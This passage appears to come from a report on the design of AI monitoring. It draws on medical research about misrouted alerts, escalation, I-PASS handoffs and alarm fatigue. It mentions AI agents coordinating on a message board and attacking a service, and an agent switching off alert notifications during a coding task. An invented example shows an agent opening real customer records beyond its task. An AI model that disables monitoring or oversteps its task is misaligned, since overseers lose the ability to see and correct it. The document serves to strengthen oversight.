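Automatic assignment can fail in its own way. Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009), in *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, studied why clinicians at their own hospital weren't responding to positive results from a test for hidden blood in the stool, an early sign of bowel cancer. The hospital already sent a mandatory electronic alert for every positive result, but 40% of the alerts had no documented response after two weeks.

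The researchers interviewed 11 people and tracked 490 alerts between May 2008 and March 2009. Patients did the test at home on a card and were supposed to return it to the laboratory. Many never did, so the laboratory entered an order only when a card arrived. If the card didn't name the clinician who had requested the test, a technician listed a member of the laboratory staff as the person who had ordered it. This workaround should have been harmless, because the software was supposed to send every high-priority alert to the patient's primary care clinician as well.

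Some alerts did not reach the clinician because the setting that determined the default recipients was wrong. When a laboratory employee stood in as the ordering clinician, only that employee received the alert, and they did not know that the clinician had been left out. About a third of positive results were misdirected this way. The software had followed its rule and put a real person's name on every alert, so none looked unassigned. But the employee it named could not examine the patient or order a colonoscopy, and had no reason to think that anyone was waiting for them to act.

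On 28 November 2008 the hospital corrected the setting by linking each patient to their own clinician for tests that someone else had ordered. Before the change, 29.9% of the 117 misrouted alerts received no response within 30 days, the researchers' limit for timely follow-up. Afterwards, 5.4% of 55 alerts of the same type missed that limit, and the rate stayed low for the four months that the researchers kept checking.

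Alerts that had always gone to the right clinician hardly changed, with 4.5% lacking timely follow-up before the correction and 6.6% after it, which suggests that a general improvement at the hospital doesn't explain the fall in missed follow-up among the alerts that were corrected. The second period was short, and the number of patients without timely follow-up in the corrected group was small, at 3 of 55 (5.4%), but the fall from 35 of 117 is too large to put down to chance.

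Seven in ten of the misrouted results still received timely follow-up by some other route. This may have hidden the fault, since clinicians who sometimes heard about a positive result had less reason to suspect the system. Singh and colleagues could not find out when or how the wrong setting had entered the software. They found no delayed cancer diagnosis among the patients in the study.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it sends each alert to whoever started the job. People start most jobs, but automated accounts start some, and for those the software fills in a default name, perhaps the engineer who set up the account two years ago. Every alert then has an owner on paper, but the alerts from automated jobs go to someone who can't say what the job was meant to do and who reasonably assumes that the people running it have been told.

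### Trials of paging and escalation

The first half of the proposal is getting the alert to the right person. The intensive care pilot *Push notifications for critical labs results* shows why hospitals have tried to automate this step. Laboratory staff mostly reached a clinician about a critical result within 10 minutes, but many calls took longer, and the technicians often blamed the delay on calling the wrong clinician or getting no call back.

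Two randomised trials tested whether a computer could do better by paging the responsible doctor directly. *Improving Response to Critical Laboratory Results with Automation* (Kuperman, Teich and colleagues, 1999) reports one of them, which covered medical and surgical inpatients at a large academic hospital for two months on each service. The system looked for 12 dangerous conditions involving laboratory results and medicines. Automatic paging shortened the time between a result becoming available and a doctor ordering appropriate treatment, which was the trial's main measure.

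The second trial took place on the general medicine teaching units of another academic hospital between February and May 2006. In its usual-care group, a technician telephoned the patient's ward. The researchers had full timings for 165 critical results from 108 patients. The median response time was 16 minutes when the computer paged the doctor and 39.5 minutes when the technician telephoned the ward, but a gap of this size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.33).

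The spread of times is more informative than the medians, because the slowest alerts are the ones close to being lost and so matter most to someone designing an alert system. A quarter of the paged results took more than 141 minutes to produce an order, and a quarter of the telephoned results took more than 104.5 minutes. Paging seems to have sped up the quick responses but not the slow ones, although the trial was too small to be sure of either. A second deadline and a backup are meant for the slow alerts, and a page to one doctor provides neither.

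The trials may also disagree because they added paging to different existing procedures. Where a technician already telephones the ward about a result, a page only changes how the ward is told. Some conditions in the earlier trial depended on a patient's medicines as well as a laboratory value, so a technician looking only at the value might not have called anyone. If that explanation is right, paging helps most with problems that staff would not otherwise have been told about.

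In later work, faster contact did not clearly help patients. Etchells, Adhikari and colleagues (2011), in *Real-time automated paging and decision support for critical laboratory abnormalities*, compared periods with the alerting system on and off, and concluded that it improved neither treatment nor outcomes. The rate of adverse events within 48 hours was 42% with the system on and 33% with it off. That difference (p = 0.06) is weak evidence that the alerts did harm and no evidence that they helped.

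Two more trials, described in the systematic review *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, come closer to time-based escalation because both concerned follow-up that was already late. In the first, a randomised trial, Murphy and colleagues (2015) used an algorithm to search records for patients whose investigation for possible cancer seemed to have stalled. In the trial, the intervention shortened the time to diagnostic evaluation and increased the number of patients who received follow-up.

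Meyer, Murphy and Singh (2016) then examined how to tell clinicians about such delays. The team combined an algorithm with a manual review of the records to remove false alarms before contacting clinicians. It contacted the clinician first by e-mail, then by telephone, and finally informed the clinic's director. Patients received more timely follow-up and diagnosis. According to the review, clinicians who did not respond made the intervention less effective, and the team needed back-up strategies.

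Escalation recovered patients whom the ordinary system had lost track of, so the extra steps were worth having. But a message to a more senior person can also go unanswered, so the final step needs either someone who will act on the case themselves or a rule that takes effect automatically.

Clinicians had understandable reasons for being slow. In focus groups held by Hysong and colleagues, one clinician reported getting 60 to 70 alerts a day and spending two or three minutes on each, which adds 2 to 3.5 hours of reading to a full day of patients. Giving a clinician with that workload a deadline affects who gets blamed for a missed alert more than how many alerts the clinician can read.

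### When all the levels fail together

Adding levels of escalation looks very powerful on paper. Suppose the owner, the backup and the manager each miss 20% of the alerts that reach them, and that one person's miss has no bearing on another's. An alert is lost only if all three miss it:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

That is 0.8%, or eight alerts in a thousand, from three people who are individually rather unreliable.

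The assumption that the misses are independent is doing most of the work. Suppose that a company holiday takes all three people away from their screens 5% of the time, and that they behave as before for the other 95%. Every alert that arrives in the holiday periods is lost, so the total becomes:

(0.05 × 1) + (0.95 × 0.008) = 0.0576

The loss is now about 5.8%, seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the holidays. Adding a fourth person who takes the same holidays reduces it only to 5.2%. Training everyone until they miss 10% of alerts instead of 20% brings it to 5.1%.

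Changing who is third in line helps far more. If the manager works in a country with a different calendar and still misses only 20% of alerts, the share missed during holidays falls from 100% to 20%, and the total drops to about 1.8%. This suggests that a backup whose location and working hours differ from the owner's is a better choice than the colleague at the next desk. The percentages are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own from past alerts.

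Holidays are only one reason all three people might fail at once. They may all depend on the same messaging service, or be in the same meeting about the same emergency. They may also share a belief, and a backup with the same background as the on-call staff of 27 June might well have agreed that the test could continue. Timed escalation triggers only when nobody responds, and the staff did respond that Saturday.

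### OpenAI's plan for escalation and ownership

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed changes that address the June decision more directly. In its August 2026 technical report, the company proposed adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning model conduct that the developers did not intend, to its incident response plan.

The framework's first element is the set of escalation triggers that staff seem to have lacked in June. The framework is to define which behaviours require escalation, grade them by severity and fix the response for each grade. OpenAI's examples include unauthorised coordination, attempts to get round a boundary and getting round another company's security controls. Under such a rule, the message board would have been a reason to escalate on 27 June whatever the on-call staff thought of it. They would still have had to recognise the board as coordination,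 which they apparently did.

The protocol is also meant to cover behaviour that employees notice themselves, as the team did in May. If the plan works, employee reports would go through the same process as automated flags and use the same severity grades.

The plan is vaguer about ownership. OpenAI says it will specify more precisely which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety staff. That is an improvement if nobody knew whom to call, but it doesn't give the incident an owner, and the teams could each expect another to lead. The report does not say whether one person will be responsible for each incident until it closes.

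The last element is settling in advance who may make which decision. OpenAI lists decisions to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, notify the people affected and approve a restart. Authority to restart deserves as much care as authority to stop. If someone had been required to sign off before the tests resumed on 7 July, that person would have had a reason to ask why the agents had been attacking the service.

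OpenAI has also set a deadline for the most severe alerts from its monitors of models' chains of thought. If the paged teams can't establish within 30 minutes that a flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Responders who receive such a page may end the experiment themselves. This was already in the company's procedures in August, but most of the rest was still planned. OpenAI was developing the triggers and planned to clarify the decision rights. It has published no figures on how often staff meet the deadline.

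### Checking that alerts still arrive

Each deadline starts when an alert reaches its owner, so if a fault stops the alert from arriving, none of the later steps happen. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had switched off alert notifications during an internal coding task while the monitor kept running, according to Reuters and Entrelíneas (2026). The backup can't help in such a case because the software never registers a missed deadline.

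A test alert is the simplest way to find out whether alerts reach their owners. Staff or software give the monitor a harmless, made-up record of an agent doing something the monitor should flag, then check that the right person receives the alert. The test has to start at the monitor's input, because a message sent straight to the on-call phone tests only the phone and not the steps before it.

A missing test alert should raise an alarm. For example, if a test is due on the duty phone every morning at ten and none has arrived by ten past, software can call the engineer who maintains the system. That call needs to go through a different service from the alerts, or the same fault will block both. With a daily test, a broken route could go unnoticed for about a day, compared with about eleven months for Anthropic's disconnected classifier.

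The choice of test cases matters as much as how often the tests are run. In the Houston hospital, a test result with a clinician's name on the card would have reached that clinician every time. The failure appeared only when the name was missing, so someone who tried only cards with names would have concluded that the system worked. An AI company should test each branch of its routing rules, including jobs with no human owner, owners on leave, owners who have left the company and categories that rarely occur. It should also occasionally leave a test alert unanswered to see whether the alert moves to the backup when the deadline passes.

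Each test alert that reaches a person interrupts them, and reviewers who see one every day may start to assume that an odd-looking alert is another test. Software can confirm the daily delivery without alerting anyone, and reviewers can receive a small number of tests, with a label that appears only after they record a disposition. These tests also measure how long a reviewer takes to respond and whether the decision was right.

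Comparing counts also helps catch lost alerts. A monitor usually records what it flagged, and the ticketing system records what people received. If the monitor logged 40 flags for review last week and reviewers received 31, somebody can trace the nine that are missing. Singh and colleagues found the fault in Houston in a similar way, by following individual alerts and checking who had received each one. They recommended that hospitals continuously monitor the delivery of abnormal results.

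OpenAI's August plan includes automated probers, programs that regularly test whether its security controls work as intended. The company has not said whether the probers check that alerts reach a person. In October, the monitor was still raising flags but people had stopped receiving them, so a prober that checked only whether the monitor raised a flag would have missed the failure.

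## Handing open alerts to the next shift

An alert's owner can be responsible for it only while at work. An investigation that starts late in a shift often continues after the shift ends, so the owner has to hand it to someone who doesn't know the case. People who would fix shift handoffs first think alerts are most at risk at this point, because what the first reviewer knew does not reach the next one.

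The incoming reviewer can open the logs behind an alert, but what the outgoing reviewer worked out from them is lost unless she says it or writes it down. She may be waiting for a reply from an engineer, and some detail made her keep the alert open when she could have closed it. She has also ruled things out, and a successor who doesn't know which ones may spend an hour repeating the work or assume she checked something she never looked at.

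### What the night doctor was not told

Hospital doctors call this transfer "sign-out". At the University of Chicago in 2004, first-year doctors (interns) printed a sheet about their patients each evening and talked a colleague through it before going home. In *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement*, Arora, Johnson and colleagues (2005) interviewed 26 interns caring for a total of 82 patients and asked whether anything bad had happened, or almost happened, because the latest sign-out was poor.

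The interns described 25 incidents, 21 of which left a doctor unsure what to do. One covering intern took more than six calls in a night about a patient whose blood pressure was often above 200. The problem was two days old, but nobody had mentioned it. Later that day, the patient's own intern complained that the covering intern had not passed on the need for an intravenous drug.

Several covering interns investigated problems that the day team had already worked through, and felt they were "starting from scratch". Others knew what the day team had decided but not why. They might see that a patient was not on antibiotics without knowing whether a colleague had decided against them or forgotten. The interns also recalled the worst sign-out failure they had been involved in over the past year. In five of those 21 cases, the written sheet left out a patient's instruction not to be resuscitated,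 and staff resuscitated the patient as a result.

Extra handoffs made things worse. On some nights a third doctor took over at midnight, so each patient was handed over three times in 24 hours. In three incidents, the patient's own intern heard nothing from the midnight doctor and had to track down the colleague who had covered the evening.

The interviews took place at one hospital and relied on memory. The interviewer was a former chief resident there, so some interns may have been reluctant to report colleagues' mistakes. Arora and colleagues also collected only failures, so their work describes how sign-out goes wrong but not how often.

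*Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care* (Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz, 2008) examined 88 sign-out sessions at Yale-New Haven Hospital, covering 503 patient handoffs. Inadequate sign-outs led to delayed treatment, wasted effort or duplicated work hours later. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Sign-out inadequacies during transfers really do endanger patients* attributes most of these problems to six kinds of omission. One was the patient's current condition, which the night intern needed to decide whom to see first. A reviewer who inherits 14 open alerts has the same difficulty if the previous reviewer didn't note which ones were worrying.

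### Do patients come to harm?

The classic evidence of harm comes from an older study, *Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?* (Petersen, Brennan and colleagues, 1994), which followed all 3,146 patients admitted to the medical service of an urban teaching hospital over four months. Doctors reported complications confidentially, and three senior physicians judged that better care might have prevented 54 of them. The researchers matched each affected patient with two similar patients and compared who had been looking after them.

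Of the patients who had a preventable complication, 26% were being covered by a doctor from another team at the time, compared with 12% of the matched patients. After adjustment for how ill the patients were and for other factors, the odds of such a complication were 6.1 times as high under another team's doctor. With only 54 cases, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 26.7. Doctors from other teams also tend to cover at night, when fewer senior staff are in the hospital, so unfamiliarity with the patient may not be the whole explanation.

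Later studies did not find the same thing. Fletcher, Singh and Schapira (2016), in *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events*, followed patients at three internal medicine training sites and found no relationship between changes of doctor and harm. O'Leary, Turner and Christensen (2015), in *The effect of hospitalist discontinuity on adverse events*, found none for transfers between hospitalists, doctors who specialise in inpatient care. Hospitals may have improved their sign-outs in the twenty years between, or the 1994 result may have been partly due to chance.

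Writers on handoffs often cite a much higher figure. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* attributes two-thirds of sentinel events, which are unexpected deaths or serious injuries, to ineffective handoffs. Arora and colleagues give a similar figure, over 60%, but for communication failures of every kind. The claim about handoffs seems to have grown through repetition.

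### Results that arrive after the patient has left

Discharge from hospital is also a handoff, and a harder one, because the hospital doctor and the doctor who takes over may never speak. Roy and colleagues studied 2,644 consecutive patients discharged from two academic hospitals between February and June 2004 (*Patient safety concerns arising from test results that return after hospital discharge*, 2005). For 1,095 of them, or 41%, at least one test result came back after discharge. A reviewing physician judged that 191 of the 2,033 late results might call for action.

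The researchers sent surveys about 155 of those results and received 105 replies. In 65 of the replies, the doctors had not known about the result. They agreed that 24 of these 65 results called for action, eight of them urgently. The study could not establish whether any patient was harmed as a consequence.

Most late results don't matter, so the few that do are easy to miss. A reviewer who closes an alert while an export is still running is like a doctor who discharges a patient before all the test results are back. The exported file will probably be unremarkable, and it will go to someone who has moved on to other work.

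A hospital discharge summary is supposed to tell the next doctor what to expect. Martin Were, a researcher at the Regenstrief Institute in Indiana, and his colleagues checked summaries against test results that came back later. Medical Xpress (2009) reported that 72% of the results requiring a change of treatment were missing from the summaries, and that only 67% of summaries named the outpatient doctor responsible for following up.

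A hospital can bypass the summary by having software send each late result to both the hospital doctor and the primary care doctor. Dalal, Roy and colleagues (2013) tested this at a large Boston hospital in *Impact of an automated email notification system for results of tests pending*. They randomly assigned physicians, along with their patients, to receive an automated e-mail when a pending result was final or to carry on as usual, then asked the physicians whether they knew about the results. Dalal, Schaffer and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Impact of Automated Notification on Follow-up of Actionable Tests Pending*, their paper on a second trial, that the e-mails had roughly doubled awareness among both hospital and primary care doctors.

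This is stronger evidence than most of the work on handoffs because the researchers assigned the e-mails at random. It concerns what doctors said they knew, though, which is necessary for action but doesn't guarantee it. For AI monitoring, an easy lesson to apply is that late evidence should go to whoever owns the alert when it arrives, not to the person who asked for it.

### The I-PASS script

The best-known remedy for poor handoff conversations is I-PASS, a script that Amy Starmer of Boston Children's Hospital developed with colleagues. Its letters stand for five items that the outgoing doctor covers in the same order for every patient.

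- Illness severity comes first: whether the patient is stable, unstable or someone to keep an eye on. The receiver knows from the start how closely to listen.

- The patient summary gives a one-line statement of the case, the events that led to admission, what has happened in hospital, the current assessment and the plan.

- The action list says what the next doctor has to do. If there is nothing to do, the outgoing doctor says so, because a blank could also mean that somebody forgot.

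- Situation awareness and contingency plans cover what might go wrong during the shift and what to do if it does. Again, a doctor who expects no trouble says that aloud.

- Synthesis by receiver means that the incoming doctor repeats the main points and the outgoing doctor corrects any mistakes.

In Arora's interviews, the night doctor had often not heard about a problem that the day team could have predicted. The fourth item is meant to prevent this. The fifth is the only point in the script where anyone can discover that a message has not got through, so if it is skipped, the outgoing doctor goes home not knowing what her colleague heard.

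Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tried the script on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted again in the same months a year later. Besides the mnemonic, the programme included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role-play, a computer module, senior doctors who watched handoffs and gave feedback, and a publicity campaign with its own logo.

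Research nurses searched the records for errors five days a week. Two physicians classified each suspected error without knowing whether the case came from before or after the change. The counts covered 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that no one could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |
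| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medicines | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Errors in history-taking and examination | 0.8 | 0 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance. The changes in medication errors, the largest category, and in unpreventable harm are small enough that they could be due to chance. Handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

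### What a before-and-after comparison can't rule out

Every hospital in the study adopted I-PASS, so there was no concurrent control group. The hospitals started in three staggered waves, which makes a single outside event a less likely explanation for the results, and comparing matched seasons accounts for winter illness. But a gradual improvement across all the hospitals, from another safety campaign or better software, would still look like an effect of I-PASS.

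The doctors being studied knew about the programme, and so did the nurses who looked for errors. Doctors who know that researchers are recording their handoffs may take more care over everything else for a few months. Nurses who expect the programme to work may search a little less hard once it starts. Starmer and colleagues point out that unpreventable harm stayed level, and it might have fallen if the nurses had searched less carefully. That is a fair argument, but injuries are easier to find than near misses, and near misses and harmless errors made up about four-fifths of the total.

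The last row of the table, where errors in history-taking and examination fell from 43 to zero, deserves some suspicion. Doctors make many of those mistakes when a patient is admitted, and it is hard to see how a script for the change of shift could eliminate them. Some of the fall may reflect a change in how people noticed or classified errors.

The results also varied by hospital, with significantly fewer errors at six of the nine. The largest fall was from 54.0 to 29.8 errors per 100 admissions, while at another hospital the rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0, though that rise could be chance. Written and spoken handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, and the researchers could not explain why three of them had no clear reduction in errors. They also could not tell which part of the programme mattered, because every hospital received all of it. If a company copied the five headings into its ticketing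 system but skipped the training and the observers, it would be using a version that the study did not test.

A 2023 follow-up by Starmer and colleagues, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, covered adult and children's wards across 32 hospitals. Reported harm connected with handoffs fell by 47%, which answers the worry that the script works only in paediatrics. However, the study is another before-and-after comparison, and it relies on doctors' reports, so enthusiasm for the programme could have influenced the numbers more easily than in the first study.

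A smaller study suggests that handoff documents improve more readily than patient outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 electronic handoffs from before the intervention and the 18 months after it. Eight of nine quality measures were still better at the end, which is encouraging because such habits tend to fade. Readmissions, infections and blood clots did not differ significantly. These complications are fairly uncommon and many are unrelated to handoffs, so the study may have missed a modest benefit.

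### Handoffs that did no measurable harm

If transfers are dangerous in themselves, patients who go through more of them should have worse outcomes. Anaesthesia allows a clean test of this, because anaesthetists sometimes hand over completely to a colleague during an operation.

*Association Between Handover of Anesthesia Care and Adverse Postoperative Outcomes* (Jones, Cherry and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. Within 30 days, 44% of patients whose anaesthetist had handed over completely to another had died, returned to hospital or suffered a major complication, compared with 29% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients and their operations reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points, which would still be a large harm if the handovers caused it.

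Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences between operations. Operations that run long or late into the evening are more likely to outlast an anaesthetist's shift, and they often run long because something has gone wrong. The handoff could therefore be a sign of a difficult operation rather than a cause of the bad result.

Meersch and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem in the HandiCAP trial by randomly assigning about 1,800 seriously ill patients at 12 German hospitals either to a complete handoff during surgery or to one anaesthetist throughout. The same combination of death, readmission and complications occurred in 30% of the patients who had a handoff and 33% of those who did not. Allowing for chance, the results are compatible with a small benefit or with harm of up to about two percentage points, but not with the 6.8-point gap in the Ontario study. The patients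 and the country differed between the two studies, but the simplest explanation is that most of the earlier gap came from differences between the operations.

Limits on trainee doctors' shift length offer another comparison, since they reduce fatigue but increase the number of handoffs. In the FIRST trial, published in 2016, Bilimoria and colleagues randomly assigned 117 American surgical training programmes either to the standard limits or to flexible rules that let trainees stay longer with their patients. Under the flexible rules, 32% of trainees reported handing over patients with active problems, compared with 46% under the standard limits. Death or serious complications affected 9.1% of patients under the flexible rules and 9.0% under the standard limits.

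This result is weaker evidence about handoffs than it first appears. The flexible rules changed two things at once, so the harm from tired surgeons may have cancelled the benefit of fewer transfers. Both effects may also have been very small.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we consider the number of handoffs separately from their quality. Jones, Meersch and Bilimoria examined whether more handoffs cause harm, while Starmer's group examined the benefits of improving them. An extra handoff may do very little harm where people already hand off well, and a script may still help where they do it badly.

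The setting probably matters too. An anaesthetist hands over one patient, who is in front of both doctors with the monitors running. A ward doctor hands over a dozen, mostly out of sight, to someone who will also be looking after other doctors' patients. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* notes that the night shift brings more patients per doctor and less supervision. Handing over a queue of half-investigated alerts looks more like the ward handoff, because the reviewers' reasoning isn't on any screen and the incoming person inherits many cases at once.

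If that is right, an AI company has little reason to lengthen its reviewers' shifts just to avoid handoffs. It has a stronger, though not conclusive, reason to improve what reviewers tell each other at the change of shift.

### A Friday alert, handed over twice

In this invented example, a monitor flags a coding agent at 15:40 on a Friday. The agent was asked to tidy the layout of a billing report, but it has tried three times to open a store of customer records. The routing rule rates the alert as moderate, makes Lena its owner and gives her three working days to record a disposition.

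When her shift ends at 18:00, she knows that the red team has no exercise that day and that the agent's account is allowed to read the store, so the attempts break no access rule. They still bother her because Marcus, the engineer who started the job, instructed the agent to use made-up test data. He has not answered her message. The access log, which will show whether the agent read any real records, is due at 20:00. The job will run again at 02:00 on Saturday with a larger set of files.

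In the first version, Lena types "Looked into this, probably fine, waiting on log" and goes home. Omar, who reviews alerts from 18:00 until 02:00, has 14 open alerts. He reads "probably fine" and starts with the others. The log arrives in Lena's inbox at 20:00, and at 02:00 the job runs again. She opens the log at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after she left, and finds that the agent read real customer records on Friday. The second run had the same access.

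The alert had a named owner all weekend. Its deadline was Wednesday afternoon, so it was on nobody's overdue list and no backup received it. Lena's note was accurate, but it left out her reason for suspicion, the time of the next run and the need for someone to read the log that night.

In the second version, she spends a few minutes with Omar and a form adapted from I-PASS.

- Severity: moderate, but it could become serious tonight.

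- Summary: a coding agent tried three times to open customer records that its task didn't call for, after an instruction to use test data. Lena has ruled out a red-team exercise by checking the schedule. She has not ruled out that the agent read real records. Her guess, which she labels as a guess, is that it confused two file names.

- Actions: read the access log at 20:00, which will now go to Omar. Telephone Marcus at 20:30 if he still hasn't replied.

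- What could go wrong: the job runs again at 02:00. If the log shows real records, or hasn't arrived by 01:00, hold the job. The on-call engineer for the billing system can do that.

- Receiver's summary and acceptance: Omar says that he will read the log and hold the job if it shows real records. Lena reminds him to hold it if the log is missing as well. He repeats that, and at 18:05 he presses "accept".

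Lena remains the owner until Omar presses the button, so silence doesn't count as agreement. This goes further than the hospital script, in which the receiver shows that he has understood but doesn't formally take the case. Omar can refuse if he is in the middle of a critical alert, and Lena then has to find another reviewer or take her alert to the head of the shift. The Wednesday deadline doesn't change, because otherwise an alert could pass from shift to shift indefinitely without ever being late.

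The log arrives at 20:10 and shows real records. At 20:20 Omar has the job held and raises the alert to serious. This assumes that someone is working on a Friday evening. Otherwise, Lena's safest course would be to have the job held before she went home.

Talking through all 14 alerts would take 35 minutes, based on the 2.5 minutes per patient that Starmer's group measured. At the end of a long shift, people would soon start skipping it. Lena could reasonably discuss only the alerts that someone has begun to investigate and leave the untouched ones in the queue with their severity grades.

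A good handoff can also pass on a mistaken judgement. Omar hears Lena's guess about the file names before he has seen any evidence, so he may read the log less sceptically. It helps if she separates what she saw from what she thinks. He also has less reason than she does to defend her explanation, because he hasn't spent two hours arriving at it.

A company can check its handoffs much as the I-PASS researchers did, by taking a random sample of written documents and audio recordings and counting how many include each item. For alerts, a supervisor could read 20 handoff notes a month and look for the reason for suspicion, the list of what the reviewer ruled out and a recorded acceptance. The company could also compare how long alerts stay open when they change hands and when one person handles them throughout. This comparison needs the same caution as the Ontario records, because difficult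 alerts take longer and so are more likely to outlast a shift.

Software could also list on each form the past month's closed alerts from the same job or service, with the reason each was closed, so that a dismissed alert like OpenAI's of 27 June stays visible. This would add no work for the outgoing reviewer.

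## Sending reviewers fewer alerts

In the invented Friday example, Omar still had 14 open alerts after a good handoff. People who want to raise precision first think the problem is the number of alerts, and that reviewers miss some because most are worthless. Someone who has opened forty false alarms will skim the next alert, even if it has a clear owner and a colleague handed it over well. Owners, deadlines and handoff forms also add a little work to every alert, so on this view a company should cut the useless ones before it writes any rota or rule.

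The 2026 cases only partly support this. Reuters' sources said OpenAI staff struggled with the volume of test data, but people read each of the three alerts that the company's tools raised that summer. The argument may matter more in future, as monitors cover more traffic.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are serious. The monitor catches 90% of the serious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

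Real alerts: 0.9 × 10 = 9

False alerts: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000

Precision: 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer who opens one of these alerts has less than a 1% chance of finding a real problem, even though the monitor classifies 99% of sessions correctly. Serious sessions are so rare that a small error rate on the other sessions produces far more false alerts than true ones. A more sensitive monitor would barely help, because catching all ten serious sessions would raise precision only to 1%.

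If the monitor wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions, reviewers get about 109 alerts a day, 8% of them real. At five minutes per alert, daily reading falls from 84 hours to 9, or from more than ten full shifts to about one. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 11,000.

This calculation keeps the catch rate at 90%, but a stricter monitor usually misses more. The number that matters is how many serious sessions a person ends up recognising:

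serious sessions × share the monitor flags × share of those that reviewers recognise

Suppose there are 10 serious sessions a day, the monitor catches 90% of them, and hurried reviewers recognise half of those in the long queue. They find 10 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.5 a day. If a stricter monitor catches only 70%, but reviewers with time to read recognise 80% of those, they find 5.6, so the stricter monitor helps. But if the hurried reviewers had recognised 75%, they would have found 6.75, more than with the stricter monitor. Whether sending fewer alerts helps therefore depends on how much better people judge when they have less to read. Hospital researchers have tried to measure something close to that.

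### Counting alarms in hospitals

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that warned of six important heart rhythm disturbances and judged 88.8% of those alarms false.

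Many of the accurate alarms were useless too. Of 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. An AI monitor can likewise raise a useless alert by misreading what an agent did, or by correctly flagging something odd that the agent was allowed to do. Better detection fixes only the misreadings. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review of 69 papers on software remedies, found that most addressed technically false alarms. It called for more work on accurate alarms that need no response.

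Other hospitals have similar figures. Paine, Goel and colleagues reviewed 24 observational studies in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* and found that the share of alarms that needed any action ranged from under 1% to 36%.

A doctor's electronic inbox is more like a reviewer's queue than a beeping monitor is. Murphy, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *The Burden of Inbox Notifications in Commercial Electronic Health Records*, counted notifications at three large practices in Texas. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the 46 primary care doctors received an average of 77 per working day, and the 46 specialists received 29. Test results made up a fifth of the primary care notifications, so about 15 a day arrived among some 60 others. If each notification takes 52 seconds, as other research estimates, 77 take 67 minutes. The count does not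 show how many results the doctors missed.

*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, reports 98 alarm-related events in the commission's database from January 2009 to June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death. In 36 of the 98 events, staff had inappropriately turned alarms off. In one 2010 case, staff took an hour to respond as a patient's heart rate rose and his blood oxygen fell, and he later died.

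The Joint Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor but published no count for it. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond slowly or not at all after too many useless alarms. Most hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the figures can't show how common the events are. Investigators may also be quick to identify fatigue as a factor after a death, because nearly every ward has too many alarms, including wards where nobody died.

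### Do useless alarms slow people down?

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Reviewers watched the recordings and judged that 87.1% of alarms in intensive care and 99.0% on the general ward had needed no response. The researchers then timed how long nurses took to check on a patient when an alarm sounded with no staff in the room, and compared this with the number of alarms from the same patient over the previous two hours that had needed no response.

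| Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model. In the raw ward figures, the median response was no slower for the patients with the most useless alarms (8.3 minutes) than for those with the fewest (9.8 minutes). But nurses answered three-quarters of the alarms within 57.6 minutes in the first group, compared with 17.8 minutes in the second. If the useless alarms caused the delay, they did so mostly by lengthening the slowest responses, where a real alert is most likely to get lost.

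The study can't establish the cause because it was too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill the patients were. A nurse who has just checked a wriggling baby four times may also be sensibly guessing that the fifth alarm doesn't need attention. Sessions took place only during the day on weekdays.

In a study included in Paine's review, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues found that nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and about 45 seconds or less to the others. They found no link between response time and the number of false alarms. If that is right, the total number of alarms matters more than how many are false, and removing accurate but trivial alerts would help as much as removing false ones.

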